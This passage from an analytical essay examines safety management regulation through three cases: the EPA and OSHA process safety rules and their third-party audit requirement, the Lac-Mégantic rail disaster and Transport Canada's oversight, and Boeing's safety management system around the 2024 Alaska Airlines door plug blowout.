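Serious accidents have continued under the rule, including big fires at the Martinez refinery in February 2025 and at Chevron's El Segundo refinery that October. The rule may still have prevented others, but the state has too few refineries for a change in the number of major accidents to be visible within a few years.

### The EPA's parallel rule and the accident record

The EPA has had a similar rule since 1996, meant to protect the public as well as workers. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen it, describes the strictest of the rule's three tiers as "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's rule. The EPA mainly adds requirements that a company analyse its worst possible release, report its past accidents and send the agency a summary of its risk management programme.

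These reports give some idea of how the plants are doing:

| Year | Registered facilities | Reportable accidents | Accidents per 1,000 facilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 12,396 | 147 | 11.9 |
| 2023 | 11,510 | 81 | 7.0 |

The accident rate fell by about 40 percent in nine years. EPA takes this as a sign that many plants already had successful prevention programmes and did not need the stricter requirements it adopted in 2024. That may be right, but both federal rules were already in force in 2014, so the figures cannot show what accidents would have been like without them. Newer equipment, the closure of old plants and changes in what companies report could also have contributed to the fall. A count of accidents also gives a small leak that just meets the reporting criteria the same weight as an explosion that kills 15 people.

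A comparison between states comes closer to a test, though only of an addition to the rule. New Jersey and some other places had required plants to study safer technologies, such as using a less dangerous chemical. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates in these places were not lower than the national rate, and it repealed a similar federal requirement. Three years later, when it argued for restoring the requirement, the EPA decided that the comparison could not support its earlier conclusion, because New Jersey had at most two accidents a year in the relevant industries. States that adopt strict rules may also have had older or more dangerous plants already.

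The records show more clearly which plants have accidents. Of 801 facilities that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 279 (35 percent) had another within ten years. Over the decade to 2023, 757 of roughly 12,000 facilities (about 6 percent) had at least one. A plant that has had an accident is thus more than five times as likely as an average plant to have one in the next ten years. Size must explain part of the difference, since a large refinery has far more equipment that can fail than a cold-storage warehouse does. Still, an agency with few inspectors could reasonably start with plants that have already had an accident.

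### Third-party audits and the federal rules in 2026

In 2017, the EPA required plants to bring in an outside auditor after an accident. It repealed the requirement in 2019 and restored it in 2024. Under the 2024 version, one reportable accident triggers the requirement. The lead auditor must be independent of the company and cannot take a job with it for two years afterwards, although company staff can serve on the audit team. The company has 90 days to decide how to respond to the findings. A senior officer must certify the response, and the board's audit committee must receive a copy. Plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply.

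In February 2026 the EPA proposed either scrapping the requirement or keeping a narrower version for ten years. The narrower version would apply only to plants with two accidents within five years, and would drop the two-year ban and the report to the board. The agency still believes that some plants audit themselves inadequately, but it says it has no data showing that outside audits prevent accidents. It also worries about a shortage of qualified auditors and thinks a bad audit could distract staff from the real dangers.

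The EPA is partly responsible for the lack of data. It repealed the 2017 requirement for outside audits before plants had to comply, and now proposes to repeal or narrow the 2024 one before its deadline too. This has left little to study apart from audits ordered in enforcement settlements. The audits also wouldn't cost much. The EPA expects its whole proposal to save companies around $235 to $240 million a year, but at most $7.5 million of that comes from dropping outside audits. The largest part, almost $170 million, comes from no longer making some plants install safer technology.

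The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (2026) objects that officials repeatedly asked critics to prove why the 2024 rule should stay, when the agency had already made that case. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) noted in August that the comment period had closed and a final rule was expected later in the year.

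OSHA's rule has hardly changed. A revision the agency was working on went back to an earlier stage in 2024. July's federal agenda lists it as a long-term item, which means OSHA expects to do nothing on it for at least a year, according to Orr & Reno (2026), another law firm. The rule therefore still lets every plant choose its own auditors. OSHA estimates that the rule's paperwork takes about 2.27 million hours a year across 8,970 respondents (PolicyRisk, 2026). That averages about 250 hours each, or six weeks of one person's time, though a refinery must need far more than a small store.

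If the EPA chooses the ten-year trial, it plans to compare plants' accidents before and after their outside audits. That comparison alone would make almost any audit look effective, because plants would enter the trial just after an unusually high number of accidents, and many would have fewer afterwards whatever the auditor did. In the EPA's records, 65 percent of plants that had one accident went ten years without another, and hardly any of them can have had an outside audit. The agency would learn more by also following similar plants that narrowly missed the threshold, such as those with two accidents in six years.

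## Canadian railways and the Lac-Mégantic disaster

Canadian railways have had to run safety management systems since March 2001. Transport Canada, the federal transport department, was supposed to audit the railways itself, whereas American chemical plants choose their own auditors. In 2013 a runaway train carrying crude oil derailed in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. The company that ran the train had a manual covering every part of the system the law required, and Transport Canada had audited the company twice since 2010.

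### The 2001 regulations and the older operating rules

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the official investigation of the disaster, lists the twelve components that the 2001 regulations required. These included a safety policy with yearly targets, clear responsibilities, a way to involve employees, training, accident investigation and internal audits. The component that mattered most at Lac-Mégantic was a process for identifying safety concerns, including those caused by "significant changes to railway operations", and assessing the risks.

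Railways had to send documents about their systems to the minister, but no official approved them. For each system, Transport Canada planned to review the paperwork, then do a "pre-audit" to confirm that the required processes existed, and later a "verification audit" to find out whether staff used them and whether they worked. It set no minimum frequency for verification audits, and an audit could cover as little of the system as the regional office chose.

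The older safety rules stayed in force. Inspectors still examined track, equipment and crews, and railways still had to follow the Canadian Rail Operating Rules. The process for making these rules is close to Braithwaite's model. Either a single railway or the industry's trade body, the Railway Association of Canada, drafts a rule, the unions comment on it, and the minister must approve it before it takes effect. Rule 112, on parked trains, required crews to apply "a sufficient number of hand brakes" and to test them. Each railway set its own minimum numbers.

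### How the train got loose

The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) was a regional company with about 250 miles of track in Quebec. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone brought 72 tank cars of crude oil to Nantes, about seven miles uphill from Lac-Mégantic. He parked the train on a slope on the main track, and another engineer was due to take over in the morning.

The air brakes on a parked train need a running locomotive to keep up the pressure, because every air system leaks. Hand brakes work without air, but someone has to tighten them one car at a time. MMA therefore instructed crews not to depend on the air brakes. The engineer set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives and two other cars, and none on the tank cars. To test them, he should have released all the air brakes and checked that the train stayed still. He left the locomotives' air brakes on, which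 could have held the train without any hand brakes.

The lead locomotive had been smoking heavily. Eight months earlier, MMA's repair shop had fixed its engine with an epoxy-like material because the standard repair would have cost more and taken longer. The material had since failed. The engineer and a traffic controller agreed to leave the engine running and deal with the smoke in the morning. The taxi driver who came to collect the engineer noticed oil landing on the windshield and asked the engineer whether he should leave the locomotive like that.

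Soon afterwards the engine caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions required. MMA sent a track foreman who had no experience of operating locomotives, and nobody started another one. The air began to leak away at about one pound per square inch per minute. The Board worked out what this did to the brakes:

| Braking force, in pounds | When the engineer left | Just before 1 a.m. |
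| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand brakes | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| Locomotives' air brakes | 215,500 | 97,400 |
| Total | 264,100 | 146,000 |
| Needed to hold the train | about 146,700 | about 146,700 |

The train rolled downhill, reached 65 miles per hour and left the track on a curve near the centre of town at about 1:15 a.m. Sixty-three tank cars derailed and spilled about six million litres of oil. The fire and explosions destroyed 40 buildings.

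Several other safeguards could have stopped the train. Two of the locomotives could restart themselves when the air pressure dropped, but the engineer had shut them down, unaware of an instruction to leave them running. A device on the lead locomotive would normally have braked the whole train when the firefighters cut the power, but its wiring prevented this. The siding beside the train had a derail, which throws runaway cars off the track before they reach the main line, but MMA was using that siding to store other cars.

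### What MMA's own checks missed

MMA required at least nine hand brakes on a train of that length, and the engineer set seven. The Transportation Safety Board found in tests that he would have needed between 18 and 26, depending on how hard he tightened them, so the required minimum would not have held the train either. MMA's instructions warned that slopes and heavy loads might require more than the minimum, and only a proper test could show how many.

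A working safety management system should have revealed that crews were doing the test wrongly. MMA's supervisors did unannounced checks, including 97 on this engineer since 2009, of which he failed three. But when supervisors looked at hand brakes, they usually just counted them. To check the test itself, a supervisor had to be waiting when the train arrived or read the locomotive's data recorder afterwards. MMA had not checked any Canadian employee on the test since 2009. In 2012 it did two such checks on American employees, who failed both. Those failures were a clear reason to check the crews in Quebec, some of whom also left the air brakes on during the test.

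MMA's manual listed "unintended movements" of trains as a risk, to be controlled by training and by these same checks. The company also had a board safety committee, six local committees that met every month, and a free telephone line for employees to report hazards, which nobody used. MMA had never audited its own safety management system. The engineer's periodic exams included simple multiple-choice questions about the number of hand brakes but nothing about how to test them. In 2013 the company let him take the exams at home.

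MMA also made two major changes without a formal risk assessment. It moved its crew changes to Nantes and began leaving trains there unattended. Its shipments of dangerous goods also rose by 280 percent between 2011 and 2012, almost entirely because of crude oil. Managers did discuss how the longer, heavier trains would pull and brake. They thought the parking arrangement didn't need a risk assessment because rules about securing trains already existed, and they assumed crews were following them.

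### One-person crews

MMA formally assessed its switch to one-person crews, but only because Transport Canada asked it to. Another Quebec railway had tried such crews in 1996 and had a collision on the second day. That railway could resume using them only if it met 69 conditions, including at least 120 hours of training for each engineer and devices that detect nearby trains. MMA considered these conditions unattainable.

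In 2008 Transport Canada approved a rule change that let railways use one-person crews without seeking exemptions, so MMA no longer needed to meet such conditions. Officials in Quebec repeatedly worried that MMA was a poor candidate for one-person crews. In February 2012 the department told MMA that it did not give approvals for one-person trains and that the company only had to follow the existing rules.

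MMA's assessment identified 16 risks but left out the risk that one person would now have to secure a train alone at the end of a long shift. The company planned about four hours of training, but several engineers, including the one at Nantes, got only a short briefing in a manager's office.

The Board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster. In its trials, one person could shut down four locomotives and set 18 hand brakes in a little over 17 minutes, only eight minutes longer than with seven hand brakes. Two-person crews at MMA had more consistently set the minimum number of hand brakes, but that number would not have held this train. A colleague might still have objected to the smoke, as the taxi driver did, and would have been taken more seriously. MMA's risk assessment was flawed either way, because it ignored a critical task.

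### What Transport Canada knew

Transport Canada did its pre-audit of MMA in January 2003 and found that the company's system fell short of the regulations. MMA submitted a revised version that September. The department did not audit the system again until March 2010, when its auditors interviewed 14 employees and managers and found that none of them had seen the manual. Nobody had translated it into French. MMA said it had been waiting for the department to approve the 2003 version, but the department replied that it did not approve such systems.

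If MMA's explanation was sincere, it left its safety management system unused for more than six years because of a misunderstanding about approval. Approval in advance would have prevented the delay, as would a phone call from either the company or the regulator.

The next audit, in late 2012, covered only a small part of the system, mainly accident reporting. The department ordered it after learning from the media that an MMA train had blocked a crossing for a long time. The department reviewed MMA's plans for fixing the problems found in both audits, but never checked that the company carried them out.

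Ordinary inspections came closer to identifying the danger. Inspectors had recorded badly secured equipment at MMA since 2005, including cars in the siding at Nantes. In May 2012 they noted that a crew had left equipment without testing the hand brakes. MMA usually fixed each fault, but inspectors later found similar ones. An audit of the management system was supposed to find out why the faults kept recurring.

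Oversight was much better in Atlantic Canada under the same regulations. Officials there audited the New Brunswick Southern Railway seven times between 2004 and 2013 and checked whether it had dealt with their earlier findings. Many inspectors in Quebec thought such audits wasted resources, because inspectors could do little with the results. The department's policy allowed it to prosecute a railway for breaking the regulations, but not for deficiencies in a safety management system the railway had put in place.

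In serious cases the minister could order a railway to correct its system. Officials in Ontario began preparing such an order against Rail America in 2007 because it was not following its own procedures. They gave up five years later, having concluded that they could make a railway write adequate procedures but could not make it follow them. Braithwaite's model depends on regulators having the power to make companies follow their own procedures.

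In 2014, the Board listed 18 causes and contributing factors. Besides the brakes and the fire, they included MMA's weak safety culture, its poorly functioning safety management system and the department's few, narrow audits. In recommendation R14-05, the Board asked the department to audit railways deeply and often enough to confirm that their processes were effective and their faults corrected.

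### The Auditor General's 2013 audit and the charge of deregulation

The Auditor General, Michael Ferguson, had been examining the department's oversight of all federal railways, and his staff finished their work about a week before the disaster. The department had planned to audit each of the 31 railways once every three years. Ferguson testified that it had done only 26 percent of those audits (House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities, *Evidence*, 2013). It had audited eight railways in three years, and at that pace it would have needed nearly twelve years to audit them all. The department had about 110 inspectors, but only ten were qualified to do audits, and it had estimated that it needed twenty.

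A senior official had told the same committee that the original number of audits was probably more than necessary. Ferguson said his staff had seen no analysis to support that. *Oversight of rail safety*, a report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, says the department's deputy minister, Louis Lévesque, later conceded that the gap was "not acceptable". Ferguson did not link his findings to Lac-Mégantic, since he had not investigated the accident.

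Critics have blamed the disaster on deregulation. Lévesque denied that safety management systems were a form of self-regulation. He argued that the department would "never have enough people to look everywhere all the time", so railways had to take charge of their own safety. The Robens committee had made much the same argument about British factories. The record supports him in one respect, because audits had not replaced inspections. The department did more than 20,000 inspections in 2011–12 and had inspected MMA's track on the line to Lac-Mégantic 53 times since 2009.

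The criticism fits one-person crews much better. Before 2008, a railway that wanted them needed exemptions, so the department could impose conditions. Afterwards, the main safeguard was MMA's own risk assessment, which nobody had to approve.

Other critics pointed to a lack of money and staff. A government-appointed panel had found in 2007 that the department was "inadequately resourced" for rail safety. In the 2013 hearing, the opposition MP David McGuinty said rail safety spending had stayed at about $32 million a year, less than the government was spending to advertise its economic programme. Meanwhile, shipments of crude oil on Canada's largest railways had grown from about 500 carloads in 2009 to 160,000 in 2013.

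Ferguson would not say whether the department had enough resources, because it had never worked out how many auditors it needed. Money was probably only part of the problem. The 2009 federal budget had provided $44 million over five years for rail safety, and the department had added 53 positions. Yet about a third of its inspectors and two thirds of its managers had not taken the available courses on auditing and safety management systems.

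### New regulations and 126 audits

New regulations took effect in April 2015. They again required twelve processes but described them in more detail, as the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R14-05* (2014) explains. A railway must make one executive accountable for the system, let employees report hazards without reprisal, and check whether its corrective actions work. It must also notify the minister when it starts carrying a new type of dangerous goods or plans a change that may affect safety, and hand over its risk assessment on request. The notification rule would have covered MMA's switch to one-person crews and probably its move into crude oil, although a railway that carries more of the same oil might not have to notify anyone.

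The department can now also fine railways without prosecuting them, and suspend or cancel the operating certificates they need. The minister can now order corrections when a railway has an adequate system on paper but applies it badly, which addresses the problem that the Ontario officials could not solve. These powers provide many of the steps in the enforcement pyramid between a warning letter and closing a railway.

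Some of the quickest changes had little to do with management systems. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* reports that Transport Canada banned one-person crews on trains carrying dangerous goods and that parts of the operating rules changed. Once it was clear what had gone wrong, a specific rule was an obvious way to prevent a repeat.

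Auditors began a full round of audits in 2016. By December 2020 they had completed 126, a year ahead of schedule, and had audited every federally regulated railway at least once. The department called these audits "comprehensive" but defined them as covering "some or all" of a railway's system. At the larger railways, auditors looked at two to four processes a year.

In 2019 the department reported that auditors were finding fewer missing processes and more required processes that existed but were not fully in use or effective. It took this as a sign that railways were getting used to the regulations. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if railways were complying only on paper, since a company can write a missing procedure much faster than it can change how people work. The department's examples of corrections included updating a list of applicable rules and writing a procedure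 for risk assessments.

In 2021, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's follow-up *Independent Auditor's Report* found that the department had made progress in following up inspections. In a sample of 66 inspections that required action, the department had confirmed the railway's corrections in 61, and the rest involved only minor issues. It had made less progress with audits of safety management systems. In a sample of 24, it had confirmed all the corrections in only ten and had used its standard checklist in only six. It also did not use the results of these audits when deciding where to send inspectors. One audit had found that a railway could not show it had given its employees the skills and knowledge they needed, which would have been a good reason to inspect that railway more.

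The office's main criticism was that the department still checked only whether the systems complied with the regulations. The department had not measured whether the systems made railways safer, even though a series of reviews since 2007 had urged it to assess them properly. It also could not show that its own oversight had improved safety. The office acknowledged that this is hard to measure because new technology and other factors also affect accidents.

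### Looking for effectiveness

Transport Canada defines effectiveness as the degree to which a railway's processes "produce the desired result". In its example, the process for complying with rules is effective if employees know the rules and how to follow them, and if the company notices violations, looks for their causes and fixes them. MMA's process would have failed this test because the company did not notice that its engineers were testing hand brakes incorrectly.

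In early 2022 the department finished a set of indicators for each of the twelve processes. That March it completed its first two effectiveness audits, which examined how two national freight railways handled incidents in which a train went beyond the track it had permission to use. These incidents were a persistent problem, and inspectors could rarely observe them directly.

The Transportation Safety Board published the department's summary of the results. Staff lacked adequate direction for investigating these incidents, and the companies' continuous analysis of them was not working. Their methods for checking employees' skills and knowledge were partly ineffective. The companies were not evaluating whether their procedures worked and had not developed criteria for doing so. The department had chosen to examine a known problem, so the results can't show how well the two companies managed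 other risks. Still, both had been under the regulations for 21 years and had far more money and staff than MMA.

Some of these findings are less about results than they seem. An auditor can establish that a company has no criteria for effectiveness without learning whether its trains are passing their limits less often. The findings about investigations and employees' knowledge are more useful because they concern problems that could lead to another incident.

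Since April 2022, all of the department's audits of these systems have assessed whether they are effective. At the end of 2023 the department reported that some key processes were repeatedly ineffective, and in April 2024 it issued revised indicators. The Railway Association complained that officials had written the original indicators without consulting the industry. It also said that some railways faced several audits a year, which left them no time to correct a problem and see whether the correction worked. The second complaint is fair, because an audit soon after a change can confirm that the change was made but provides little evidence of its effects.

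### The 2026 rating and the railways' reply

The Board reviews the department's response to recommendation R14-05 about once a year. From March 2015 to March 2025, it rated the response "Satisfactory Intent". In March 2026, it lowered the rating to "Unsatisfactory". The department was still reviewing the 2015 regulations, updating its method for judging effectiveness and developing a new type of inspection. It gave few details of what would change or when. Meanwhile, the Board's investigators kept finding railways whose safety management systems did not work well.

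In its own response in February, the Railway Association had said that audits had become more frequent since 2022 but "continue to highlight administrative issues" and did little to advance safety. It said that freight railways had 1.61 accidents per billion gross ton-miles in 2024, a rate 16 percent lower than in 2015. It attributed the improvement to outreach, a commitment to safety culture and $35.5 billion of investment.

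The figures are encouraging, but they don't refute the Board's criticism. Most Canadian rail accidents happen at low speed in train yards, as the Office of the Auditor General noted, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk of another disaster like Lac-Mégantic. Before July 2013, MMA had never had an unattended train run away at Nantes. If investment brought the rate down, as the association believes, the decline is not evidence that safety management systems work.

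The corrections the department chose as examples make the association's complaint about administrative issues plausible. The complaint also supports the Board's case, because if auditors mostly find faults in paperwork after four years of trying to measure effectiveness, the department has not yet learned how to measure it.

The Board's evidence has limits too. Its investigators arrive after accidents and other failures, so they mostly see systems that have failed. The association asked which deficiencies the Board meant, and the Board's 2026 assessment gave no examples. The Board's ratings have also depended heavily on what the department promised. In February 2012 the Board gave its top rating to the response to an earlier recommendation about a railway's safety management system. It then left railway safety management systems off that year's list of major safety concerns, and the Lac-Mégantic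 disaster happened in July 2013. The years of "Satisfactory Intent" after 2015 are therefore weak evidence that oversight was improving. The rating fell in 2026 because the department had failed to show results, which does not mean that railways had become more dangerous.

Transport Canada could publish how often trains at the first two railways it audited for effectiveness went beyond their limits before and after 2022. This would give some evidence of whether the audits made a difference, but it would not be conclusive. These are Canada's only two national freight railways, and the department audited both at the same time, so there is no similar company to compare them with.

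## US aviation rules and Boeing

American airlines have had to run safety management systems since 2018. The requirement took effect nearly seventeen years after the one for Canadian railways, and the airlines started from a much better safety record. The FAA issued the rule, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, in January 2015 and gave airlines three years to comply. In 2024 it extended the rule to charter operators, air tour companies and aircraft manufacturers.

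Boeing is a useful case because it promised the FAA a safety management system in 2015, long before Part 5 covered manufacturers. Two outside teams have since examined the system, one of them after a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing aircraft in January 2024.

### What Part 5 requires

When the FAA amended the Code of Federal Regulations in 2024, it argued that aviation companies are best able to prevent accidents because they are closest to the hazards and know their own operations best. Coglianese and Lazer make the same argument for management rules in general. Congress had also ordered the FAA to require safety management systems from manufacturers, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

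Every company under Part 5 must have a safety management system with four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. It must analyse the risks of any new or revised system. Before introducing a safeguard, it must decide whether the safeguard will make the risk acceptable. The company chooses how to decide what risk is acceptable. It must also watch for changes that could create new hazards, and have a confidential system in which employees can report problems "without concern of reprisal". If it finds a hazard that another firm, such as a supplier, could fix, it must tell that firm.

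The current Code of Federal Regulations sets these deadlines for existing companies:

| Company | Duty | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers such as Boeing | Send the FAA an implementation plan for approval | 28 November 2024 |
| Airlines | Revise their systems to meet the 2024 amendments | 28 May 2025 |
| Charter and air tour operators | Have a system in use and declare that it complies | 28 May 2027 |
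| Manufacturers such as Boeing | Have a system in use | 28 May 2027 |

A pilot who runs a charter business alone is exempt from some duties, including running a reporting system. Manufacturers have the extra duty of sending the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential reports every six months.

The rules require little official approval. The FAA proposed that airlines submit their 2024 revisions for acceptance but dropped the idea. Charter operators only have to declare that they comply. Manufacturers need approval for their plan, but the rule does not require the FAA to approve the finished system before they use it.

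In 2015 the FAA estimated that the airline rule would cost about $224 million over ten years and bring benefits of $205 million to $472 million, so at the low end it would cost slightly more than it saved. The benefit estimate was largely guesswork, because the FAA had to judge which past accidents a safety management system might have prevented.

### Certification, protected reports and the effect on airlines

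Part 5 adds to a large body of detailed rules. The FAA certifies the design of an aircraft, the manufacturer's production system and then each finished aircraft. The manufacturer must also have a quality system to make sure that every aircraft matches the approved design. The National Transportation Safety Board's report on the January 2024 accident, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), explains that the FAA expects a problem found by the quality system to prompt a risk assessment under the safety management system.

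Aviation also had protected reporting before Part 5. If a company promptly discloses a violation and fixes it, the FAA normally takes no enforcement action. Many airline employees can report their own mistakes to a joint committee of the company, the FAA and usually the union, and they rarely face punishment for what they report. This is more formal protection than the loader at the ammonia depot had, which was only a manager's promise.

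These older arrangements make it hard to tell what Part 5 has added at the airlines. The airlines' safety record is little help either, because there were already very few fatal accidents to prevent by their deadline in January 2018. No passenger died in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018.

The FAA has also been slow to improve how it evaluates airlines' safety management systems. In February 2026 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the agency still hadn't carried out all the recommendations it had received since 2019 for improving these reviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). The same audit found that the FAA had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee maintenance at United Airlines properly. The agency does now give inspectors guidance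 on how to evaluate an operator's system (FAA, 2026).

Charter operators have less experience with safety management systems. In *Business Aviation Insider* (2026), a magazine from the trade association NBAA, an employee of one charter company praised its system but warned that it "takes years to change the culture and see the benefits".

### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

The FAA leaves much of its certification work to manufacturers' own employees. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has approved designs and inspected aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The unit resembles the compliance group in Braithwaite's model, except that its members act for the state from the start. Both groups have the same weakness, which is that their members' careers depend on the company whose work they check.

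Boeing later reorganised the unit to protect its members from pressure. An expert panel found that this had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate. Managers could still influence members' salaries or their place in the ranking that decides who is laid off first. Boeing (2025) reported that a growing share of members said in a 2024 survey that they could work free from interference, which is encouraging but is the company's own account.

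### The expert panel

Boeing promised to create a safety management system in a December 2015 settlement that resolved 13 FAA investigations into alleged quality and certification lapses. The Air Current reported that Boeing announced a comprehensive system only in September 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes. The FAA accepted the system in December 2020, and it came into operation in June 2021, five and a half years after the settlement.

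Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety management in 2020, and the panel began work in March 2023. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, held over 250 interviews, and met employees at six sites. In February 2024, the FAA published the panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, which made 53 recommendations.

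The panel found that Boeing's written procedures reflected the frameworks of both the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, but did not make clear to all employees their role in the system. The procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which caused confusion, especially between sites. People at all levels were unaware of the company's safety measurements or could not tell them apart. Some interviewees, including members of the certification unit, doubted that the reporting channels would protect them from retaliation.

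This is close to paper compliance, although nothing in it suggests bad faith, since a company that constantly rewrites its procedures may be trying hard to improve them. But a reviewer at headquarters can compare a procedure with an international framework in an afternoon, while a mechanic may need months to get used to a new one.

The panel did most of its work before the January 2024 accident, so hindsight probably influenced it less than it would have a later inquiry. The panel acknowledged, however, that other quality problems that became public during its review had increased its concerns. It concentrated on the people who do delegated certification work, and production-line mechanics might have answered differently.

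### How an aircraft left the factory without four bolts

On 5 January 2024, the left door plug of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 blew out at about 14,800 feet as the aircraft climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit the airline doesn't need. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months earlier.

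The NTSB traced the missing bolts to a repair at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, workers there recorded five damaged rivets beside the plug. A contract mechanic for Spirit AeroSystems, which had built the fuselage, signed a record that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's inspectors found that they had only been painted over. Replacing them required removing the bolts and opening the plug.

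Boeing's procedure required a "removal record" for such a job, listing every step needed to put the parts back and the inspections that must follow. Boeing's log for 17 September included a note that the record had to be written before any removal. The next morning someone opened the plug without a record.

Boeing had 24 people on its door team, but the one who normally opened plugs was on leave. The four other team members investigators interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none had ever opened a plug. Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph Boeing workers exchanged that evening shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions.

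The next day a quality inspector signed off the rivet job. She checked that the required steps had signatures but did not look at the aircraft, where a wall panel already covered the plug. Because there was no removal record, the system did not require anyone to inspect the bolts. The NTSB never found out who had opened or closed the plug.

A removal record can protect an aircraft only if somebody creates it. Boeing later found paperwork for 62 earlier jobs in which workers had opened or removed door plugs, and every one had a removal record, but a search through paperwork can't find jobs that nobody documented. Inspections of about 170 other aircraft of the same model provided better evidence. The bolts were in place on all of them. Leaving the bolts out was evidently rare, but the inspections don't show how often workers put them back without creating a record.

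### What Boeing's system already knew

The removal procedure had caused trouble for at least ten years. It was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than situations that required a record. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. Boeing often responded to mistakes by adding explanations, which made the document harder to use. Between 2018 and 2023, the procedure came up in 16 compliance cases that Boeing and the FAA handled together. Employees had also complained about it through Speak Up, the company's internal reporting system.

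In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals under its safety management system. It was also assessing training, partly because experienced workers had reported that new colleagues needed more training. Boeing had finished neither assessment by the time of the accident. On 24 July it sent all employees a reminder about the paperwork for removals, but eight weeks later someone opened the Alaska Airlines plug without any paperwork.

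The NTSB concluded that Boeing's system was immature and "did not proactively identify" the risk that led to the accident. This is fair about door plugs, but Boeing had identified the broader problem. Employees had reported it and managers had started to analyse it, much as BP's audits at Texas City had found the refinery's deterioration. Boeing lacked an effective precaution to use while the analysis went on.

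It also missed a larger change in the workforce. Boeing had lost many experienced workers during the pandemic, then hired quickly, often taking people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme said the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from about half to 25 or 30 percent. Boeing's head of quality did not know of any risk assessment of this change. On-the-job training for the door team had no task list and left no records.

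The NTSB asked 15 managers, workers and contractors from the production line about the safety management system, and none could explain what it was. That alone proves little, since a mechanic can report a missing bolt without knowing the name of the system that handles the report. Most said they were comfortable raising concerns with their managers, but few had ever used the formal channels, and some feared reprisals or doubted that a report would change anything.

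The accident is better evidence of how slowly a safety management system can spread through a company than of how well Part 5 works. Boeing's system was voluntary, and the company had not planned to integrate it fully into the production line until 2025. Nearly eight years after the settlement, the system had not reached the people building aircraft.

### The FAA's part

An FAA adviser who had helped Boeing develop its safety management system told the NTSB that the agency accepted the system because it had the necessary processes and procedures. The FAA then did not audit it. One manager explained that inspectors had no guidance for overseeing a voluntary programme, and most of the inspectors interviewed had not attended training on such systems.

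The FAA completed 76 audits at Renton in the year to September 2023 and recorded 68 alleged violations, but none of these concerned the removal procedure. The FAA's enforcement files recorded repeated problems with that procedure. The agency's planning software apparently did not link these files to the choice of what to audit next, and the agency usually destroyed them after five years. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA", according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

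The inspector general had reached a similar view in an audit that began well before the accident. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective and recommended that the FAA periodically evaluate Boeing's safety management system. In its reply, the FAA set target dates as late as March 2028 for its improvements.

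Delegation probably did not cause this accident. In 2019 the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, so the agency must have certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft. By then the finished cabin wall hid the empty bolt holes. The FAA could have found the problem only by inspecting earlier in production or by noticing that Boeing kept mishandling the removal of parts.

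### Repairs to the system and to the door plug

The FAA grounded aircraft of the same model until airlines had inspected their door plugs, stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production and sent more inspectors to its factories. It also told Boeing to write a recovery plan. Boeing worked on the plan for 90 days, with detailed input from the agency, and presented it in May 2024 (FAA, 2024). The FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

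Boeing chose six measures to monitor its factories, including the share of proficient employees, hours of rework and the number of unfinished jobs on aircraft leaving final assembly. A bad result is supposed to prompt a risk assessment. The company also no longer lets a 737 move to the next position on the line with important work unfinished, unless staff have assessed the risk and have a plan for it. New members of the door team must now do each listed task ten times under supervision.

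Boeing also changed its computer system so that only people with extra training can start a removal record. This change is less convincing. It should improve the records people create, but it doesn't stop someone from opening a plug without creating one, and it could make that more tempting when no trained colleague is around.

A redesign of the plug deals more directly with the risk of missing bolts. Boeing and Spirit added two devices that hold the plug in place if the bolts are missing, and workers can't install the wall panel unless both are engaged. The bolts also hang from cords when removed, so a missing one is easy to see. These parts work even if nobody creates a removal record. In May 2025, Boeing expected to fit them to new aircraft in 2026, once it had certified the design.

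The FAA fined Boeing $3.1 million over 737 production and safety violations, a small penalty for a company of its size. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, that Boeing had paid the fine.

### Where the case stood in late 2026

Boeing must have its mandatory safety management system in use by 28 May 2027. As of early December 2026, the FAA did not appear to have announced that it had accepted it. The FAA's 2020 acceptance of Boeing's voluntary system is a poor substitute, because that decision was about whether processes existed.

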